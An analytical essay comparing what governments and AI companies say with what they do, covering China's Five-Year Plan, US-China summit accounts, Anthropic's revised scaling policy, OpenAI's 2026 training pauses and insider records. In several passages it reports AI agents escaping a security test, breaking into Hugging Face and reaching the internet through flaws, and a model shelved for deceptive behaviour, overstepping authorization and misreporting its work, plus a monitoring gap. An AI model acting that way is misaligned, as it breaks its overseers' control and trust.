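The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* presents the opposing view that China's AI strategy serves long-term development and that the companies racing to AGI are American. The Five-Year Plan gives this view considerable support. AI has clearly become a priority, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of it in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. But Costigan finds only one modest reference to general AI in the plan, and none in the government's 2026 work report, which sets out its aims for the year. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

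The Skeptic in ChinaTalk also cites budgets. The "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million, mostly on dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described involved data centres with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Officials seem to have been looking for projects that fit the leaders' new phrase rather than starting a crash programme.

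In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a larger sum, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the AI industry, and its chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security. The Believer takes this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks dislike speculative research. Both are probably right about the announcement, since a government can be committed to AI in general without being committed to AGI.

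Regulation is harder to interpret. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before opening it to the public. The Skeptic takes this to show that Beijing will slow AI down for the sake of control. However, the licensing rules delayed a product's release, and a government could impose them on chatbots while encouraging the same companies to train the most powerful models they can.

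Each side also dismisses the statements that don't suit it. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and the Believer calls this diplomatic rhetoric meant to calm Americans. Gao Wen has called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", and the Skeptic responds by citing the budgets. Neither has an independent way to tell rhetoric from policy, so a reader who starts the debate suspicious of Beijing can finish it just as suspicious.

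Chinese plans do not always predict what China does, so the modest wording of the Five-Year Plan also calls for caution. In the same DigiChina collection, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to understate what the country goes on to build. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, far more than the previous plan had suggested. If a technology succeeds, officials can do much more than the plan calls for. The 2026 instruction to researchers to "explore" AGI therefore does not limit what the government will spend on it in 2029.

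China's emphasis on applications does not necessarily reassure Washington either, because China could compete hard for markets and influence without ever trying to build AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts China's practical "AI plus" approach with an American quest for the singularity, but he also wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduces his essay, agrees that the Chinese leadership has been more pragmatic about superintelligence, but she thinks Xi's faith that AI can solve the country's problems is "no less messianic".

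### What Chinese researchers publish

Scientific papers can help check official statements, because researchers write them mainly for one another. CSET searched Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022, published in Chinese and English, for research related to general AI. Most concerned routine applications, but CSET also found a significant body of work on "AGI precursor technologies". This work involved many researchers and was concentrated around Beijing, and foreign contributions helped but did not drive it. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

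The study does show that the 2017 plan was more than rhetoric, since many Chinese scientists were working on the subjects it named. It is weaker evidence of the government's intentions. Scientists in most countries with a large AI industry publish on learning, reasoning and perception, all of which could be precursors to AGI, so the Chinese total would be more informative if compared with the same count for another country, such as Canada. The study also covers papers only through 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

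Inc. Russia reports that researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have recently published a five-stage path to AI that improves itself without human help. They give no date for reaching the final stage, and they call for strict safeguards. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has said it will put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion funding round into new models and a "fully self-learning" system. Some people in China therefore do want AGI, but these examples don't show whether the state has organised itself around that goal.

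ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that the Skeptic had the stronger case on that question. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It warned that this could change, and said it would watch for the state or major investors pooling resources while their public tone shifted. The Five-Year Plan shows more interest in general AI than its predecessors, but it doesn't amount to such a shift. "Explore" may even accurately describe Beijing's position, if its leaders want to keep AGI within reach and have not decided how much to risk on it.

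### The same questions about Washington

An analyst in Beijing would have similar trouble working out whether the American government is racing to superintelligence. Its AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which could mean building superintelligence first or selling the most chips and models. Chorzempa finds the American and Chinese plans strikingly alike in tone. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition, seek to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the risks. They differ most on the role of the state, which the Chinese plan would expand, while the American plan would mostly get the government out of the industry's way.

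President Trump's statements are blunter than the plan but not much easier to interpret. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI, Trump refused to slow the industry because "whoever wins AI wins", but said the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology (News, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports this along with Vice President JD Vance's comment that the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly".

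Trump was not keen on international rules either. In the week that Xi visited Washington, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged world leaders to put guardrails on AI. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology while America was ahead. He put the lead at one to two years, longer than Amodei's estimate.

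By then the White House had already announced a dialogue with China on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. These positions are largely compatible, since a government can refuse to slow down and still want a way to contact the other side when something goes wrong. Trump's remarks are fairly good evidence that in September 2026 he did not intend to restrain American companies. He said nothing about a decisive lead beyond wanting to keep it, so his remarks are a poor guide to how he would use one.

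Export controls are more informative than speeches because they cost American companies sales, but the evidence from them is mixed. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* defended it, arguing that if superintelligence is not close, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of a huge market. A president who expected a winner-takes-all race to end soon would have had a strong reason to refuse the sales. Trump may have doubted that the race would end soon, or he may have cared more about exports.

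Eleven months later, policy moved the other way. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The decision followed a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and the treasury and commerce secretaries had voiced different views on chip restrictions. The timing may therefore reflect that month's politics more than a plan for superintelligence. An observer in Beijing could still take the decision as proof that Washington means to hold China back whatever its leaders say at summits.

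Officials in both countries have been quick to suspect that calls for caution about AI, such as Amodei's, serve the other side. Neither government seems to have considered that he might be sincerely worried. Trump said that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give America the advantage.

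### Two accounts of the same meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports. The two countries had not held official talks on AI since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China valued those earlier talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

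The Chinese and American governments' accounts of the later meetings can be compared line by line. For September, the White House and the State Council published short texts. For November, the American account is an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the day after the meeting. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of it, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

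| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" throughout; the foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording" |
| Dialogue (September) | An SI Dialogue on risks and benefits; next exchange "by" November | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits; next exchange "in" November |
| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
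| Human control (November) | Agreement that humans must take part in military decisions involving SI | Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |

Trump objects to the word "artificial" because "it means it's fake", as he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply, which neither confirmed nor denied this but said that the ministry "attaches importance" to the American position. If Trump means AI by the new term, the two texts describe the same dialogue and the same channel. The difference in wording would become serious in an agreement to limit "super intelligence", because one government might think it had accepted limits on all advanced AI and the other only on machines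 far beyond human ability.

Both versions leave a larger gap in the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In July, for example, an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither text makes clear whether Washington would have had to report that to Beijing. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it reveals little about intentions, since a state that planned to dominate its rival would also want to avoid an accidental war.

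In a speech on 10 November, Bessent was more specific about what he wanted from the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Outsiders could then check whether each government had handed over its methods. But neither the Reuters report of Bessent's later interview nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions such an exchange or the round of talks that both governments had scheduled for November.

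Bessent instead announced an agreement on military AI, and his wording shifted during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, then that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own targets during a battle would break the first rule, but it might comply with the third if a general had ordered the attack that morning. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers a person who presses a button because a machine recommends it. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower and clearer rule that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

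In Xinhua's account, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua reports this as his view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Perhaps they did agree on military decisions and Beijing preferred not to publish it. Perhaps Bessent turned a general remark about human control into a specific commitment. Either way, the Chinese government has not made the promise in public. A public pledge might have constrained Beijing, but it would face few consequences for breaking a promise that only Washington has announced.

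A week later, Mowshowitz, who follows these negotiations closely, wrote in *AI #196* that there would be "some joint guardrails". According to the published record, these are a dialogue, an undefined channel, and a rule on military AI that one side has described in three different ways.

Governments edit their summaries of any summit, so outsiders should not read too much into every difference between the accounts. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the White House text for September, which recalls that the two countries were allies in the Second World War, credits American forces with keeping the Indo-Pacific free ever since, and records Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes the wartime alliance but omits the other two points. Shared phrases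 can also hide disagreement. Both governments say they want "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define it differently.

A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the two countries also have to decide on tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. If a Chinese text from Miami repeated the rule on military decisions, that would be stronger evidence than anything Bessent says on Beijing's behalf.

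### Priorities, permitted language and private plans

Official texts are most reliable as a guide to priorities, particularly when governments back them with money. The Five-Year Plan calls for Chinese-made hardware and software, and China's finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when government buyers compare bids. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina collection that some data centres using Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final. An outsider can be confident that Beijing wants independence from American suppliers. But the subsidies don't show whether Beijing is pursuing AGI, because they would help a company that schedules deliveries as well as one trying to build AGI.

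The texts also show what the authorities allow people to say. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, can say publicly that his company is aiming for AGI, and Costigan infers from the policy documents that such talk is acceptable as long as AGI does not become the country's only approach to AI. It would be worth noticing if Chinese founders suddenly stopped mentioning AGI, because officials might have lost interest in it or started a programme they wanted to hide.

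China's language also varies with the audience. The Five-Year Plan, which addresses Chinese officials and companies, uses phrases such as winning the "strategic initiative" and storming "heavily fortified positions". At the White House in September, Xi described competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers (Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports the speech). The plan is probably the better guide to what officials will do, since they take instructions from it. But Beijing knows that foreigners read it too, and a secret programme would not appear in either the plan or the speech.

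How a government will behave under pressure is the hardest thing to learn from a document. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi at the opening of their meeting that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Even if sincere, that assurance lasts only until either man leaves office. Both governments have also endorsed human control of AI, but so far keeping humans in control has put them at little disadvantage. They might reconsider in a crisis if their generals told them that the other side's machines were deciding faster.

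## Company promises compared with later conduct

AI companies have been making public promises about safety since at least 2023, long enough for outsiders to compare some of those promises with what the companies did later. For judging intentions, the most important question is how much a company had to give up to keep its promise, because a promise that is easy to keep reveals little.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

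In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering areas including testing, security, information sharing and research. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for all 16 companies using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately for each company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

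The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best on watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated media, at 92%, partly because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its breakdown by company fits the lower figure.

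A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security gets the same score as one with none. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even if the company also undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

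OpenAI's 83% therefore shows that it documents its practices well, but not how much it would have done without the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell them. Sharing non-public information with the government attracts fewer customers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for it. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether the commitment led them to change anything. Companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 would then report by the end of March 2027.

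### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder test, because keeping it could have become very expensive. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

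Anthropic met the first serious requirement in May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards, which included software to block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost to the company as reasonable. The company had left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them later.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped the commitment to pause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

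Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models existed. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

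In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic was blunter and blamed "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation, according to Firstpost.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review the report in some circumstances, but Anthropic's models at the time did not yet require this.

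Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some of them now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document.

Anthropic's reasons are partly convincing. Nobody can reliably enforce a threshold that cannot be measured, and a company that promises to wait for security it cannot achieve would have to stop indefinitely while others continue. But Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it reached them. Its promise depended on that hope, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when governments did not act.

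Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, before reaching the levels where keeping the promise would have hurt it most, so outsiders never found out whether it would have paused. Nine months later it delayed its next model unilaterally, although it no longer promised to do so.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after its own security failed and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold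 while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI continued to launch products during the pause, and its own list of releases shows new models on 22 and 29 September.

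OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had missed the company's safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

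The table compares these decisions with Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model.

| Decision | Was it costly? | Could outsiders check it? | Was it voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer | Yes, but OpenAI gave no total | Hardly; the account is OpenAI's own | No known law required it, but an attack on another company prompted it |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | Somewhat; product launches continued | Poorly; OpenAI announced the restart three weeks late | As above, after another security failure |
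| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, nearly two months without an upgrade to its best model | Partly; customers could see that it wasn't on sale, but not whether staff used it | Yes, though the faults could also have put customers off |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Yes, at least six weeks | Perhaps, by the evaluators working inside the company | Yes, though Amodei wants a law that would bind everyone |

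OpenAI's claim of "great cost and delays to frontier research" is the hardest part to judge. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay OpenAI chose, because it could hardly have kept running agents that were breaking into other companies, whatever its long-term plans. The delay is evidence that OpenAI wants to prevent more break-ins, but not that it wants to slow its research.

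In October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

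OpenAI cites the summer pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough. The pause is consistent with that promise, but almost any other action would have been too, because OpenAI decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's original promise was easier to break because it was more specific, so judging companies only by whether they keep their promises tends to reward vague ones.

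### Why Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

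He proposed that all frontier companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators.

Altman publicly agreed and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also made the same promise about evaluators. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not commit xAI to anything. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions ranging from people who thought the essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing to people who thought only stopping AI entirely would be enough.

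Amodei and Altman may simply have been alarmed. The essay came two months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training. Amodei also explains that he did not support a pause in 2023 because studying the weak models of that time would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He argues that today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

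A call for caution can also be good for business. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of its listing documents. Investors can take a warning that AI might take over the internet as a sign that the technology is powerful. A slowdown that bound everyone would also help the leading companies keep their lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

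Critics doubted Anthropic's motives before the essay appeared. In June the company had called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". In July, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) said in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

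The essay may also have been meant mainly to get governments to act. Amodei asked them to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he outlined a law. OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The companies may need governments even to coordinate with each other. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to pause, so the lack of such an agreement is weak evidence that they never wanted one.

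These motives can coexist, and a frightened executive and a calculating one might both want regulation, but they would probably want different laws. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect its business would like it to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This is some evidence against the commercial explanation, but it would become much weaker if Anthropic's lobbyists gave up these positions when Congress started to negotiate.

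Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when a reputation for caution could no longer help sell the listing. This timing makes it less likely that "pacing" was just a sales pitch, but it does not rule out other commercial motives, since Anthropic still has to win customers and protect its share price.

OpenAI's conduct since September is harder to interpret. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Self-improvement was what worried Amodei most directly, and Altman had said he agreed with him. Because of the rating, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Amodei's version of pacing allows companies to keep training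 and improving models as long as they take enough time over safety, so the release does not clearly contradict what Altman endorsed. But a company that had not slowed down at all might also have released the model with these safeguards.

The best evidence would be a situation where the motives led to different decisions. Anthropic could face one in January, if a competitor overtakes it before Anthropic finishes its security work. If Anthropic then extended the delay and lost customers, that would be strong evidence of alarm. If it started training on schedule and announced that the remaining problems were minor, the commercial explanation would look more likely. A similar test for OpenAI would be a model that customers wanted but its safety staff thought too dangerous to release. GPT-6.1 Astra was not such a model, because customers also want software that stays within its instructions and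 reports honestly on its work.

The fate of the proposed law would provide another test. A company that slowed down only to encourage legislation would have little reason to stay slow once Congress had passed or clearly rejected it, while one that slowed down out of fear would have a reason to stay slow in either case. The frightened company might still give up if it decided that others would overtake it, which is close to how Anthropic explained version 3.0. Outsiders would then have to judge whether competition was the real reason or an excuse.

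### Conduct when much more is at stake

All these decisions involved fairly small sacrifices. Amodei puts the gaps between the leading American companies at a few months, so a company can stop training for 11 days, or even six weeks, without falling far behind. None of the pauses required a company to give up its lead permanently, or to wait for a year while a rival approached superintelligence.

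It is unclear how higher stakes would change a company's behaviour. The power-shift problem applies to companies too, since one on the verge of superintelligence might have less to fear from the customers and regulators who restrain it today. But the danger might also be much more obvious by then, and employees and governments might find it easier to insist on stopping. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. As far as outsiders know, nobody has offered Anthropic such an agreement, so its willingness to accept one is untested.

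Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this in time and then act on it. Anthropic would have to reach this conclusion about its own product when the product was more valuable than ever. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much easier for the company to accept, because it could fix the faults it had found and resume training.

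## Court records, resignations and other accounts from inside companies

Companies write safety policies for customers, regulators and investors, so outsiders have to allow for what the company would like them to believe. Founders who email each other usually aren't writing for those readers, so although they may still flatter or bargain, they have little reason to put on a show for the public. A private statement that matches a public one from the same month makes the public one more believable, while a mismatch gives outsiders information they could not have found in published policies.

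### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they "stole a charity" when they added a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's personal diaries.

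In one of the earliest emails, from May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and support regulation. When OpenAI announced itself that December, it said it wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and did not need to make money. The two accounts are compatible, since the founders may have thought humanity would do badly if Google won, but only the private one shows that they saw themselves as in a race from the start.

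The founders' private and public statements differed more on openness. In the December announcement, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who directed the research, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI did go on publishing for years, so the announcement was not false, but anyone who took it as a lasting policy was already mistaken.

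By September 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that he feared Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI. He also told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. If Sutskever and Brockman could not tell what Altman wanted after working with him for nearly two years, outsiders who read his interviews are unlikely to do better.

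After the talks broke down, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, which matched his public statements that year. Brockman was less sure. In November 2017 he wrote in his diary that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then turned to a for-profit structure three months later, it would have been a lie. Musk's lawyers treated the diary as evidence of deceit, and OpenAI accused Musk of quoting it out of context. Brockman may have been planning to mislead a donor, or he may have been anxious to avoid doing so. Either way, the entry shows that the founders had not settled the matter. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

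The records were also awkward for Musk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself and had registered one through his family office. He had also exchanged texts with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about possibly buying OpenAI together.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. OpenAI's lawyer said the company had always been faithful to its mission. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, so there is no ruling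 on what the documents available to outsiders prove.

Journalists' interviews can fill some of the gaps. Karen Hao interviewed more than 260 people employed by or close to OpenAI for her book *Empire of AI*. In her account, the leaders who briefly removed Altman in November 2023 shared his stated goal of AGI that benefits humanity, but disagreed with him about taking private capital to reach it. Hao also told Brinkhof, in *The boomer-doomer divide within OpenAI, explained by Karen Hao*, that Musk and Altman had an egotistical motive from the beginning. The 2015 email partly supports her, because it shows that Altman wanted to beat Google, but it doesn't show whether he wanted this for his own sake.

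Evidence of this quality may become rarer. Executives across the industry have now seen lawyers use a colleague's diary in court, and they will probably be more careful about what they write down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Musk's lawsuit mostly brought out old documents, whereas employees who resign can describe what their colleagues are saying now. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post, which had 170 million views within days.

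Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, many AI leaders understate their worries in public, which is the opposite of what people assume when they dismiss the industry's warnings as marketing. But he named nobody, so outsiders can't compare any particular executive's private and public remarks.

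Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But he did not accept that the company is irresponsible, and said he believed it was trying its best.

Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, collects similar statements from Samuel Marks of Anthropic and from Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. He divides the people who build advanced AI into those who would rather be doing anything else but think the world is safer if they are involved, and those who can imagine nothing better to do. Both groups do the same work every day, so an outsider watching them could not tell them apart. A company that employs both has good reason to keep its stated purpose vague enough to suit each.

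Some commentators suspected that Coxon's exit was a stunt. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* suggests that it was coordinated with Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, which appeared a few days later, but the main evidence is the timing. One reason to doubt this is that Coxon attacked Anthropic by name two months before its stock market listing, although he thought worse of OpenAI, where he said many people had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". He has since pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. The pledge would cost him money, which suggests that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he knows what the companies' leaders intend, since a pretraining researcher may never have heard them discuss when they would stop.

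Smith lists three people who left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did: Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023), Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) and Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, earlier in 2026). He isn't sure why Coxon attracted so much more attention, but he mentions the Hugging Face attack and a famous mathematical problem that AI had just solved. Such events may affect how much attention a resignation gets, so that attention is a poor guide to how much the person knew.

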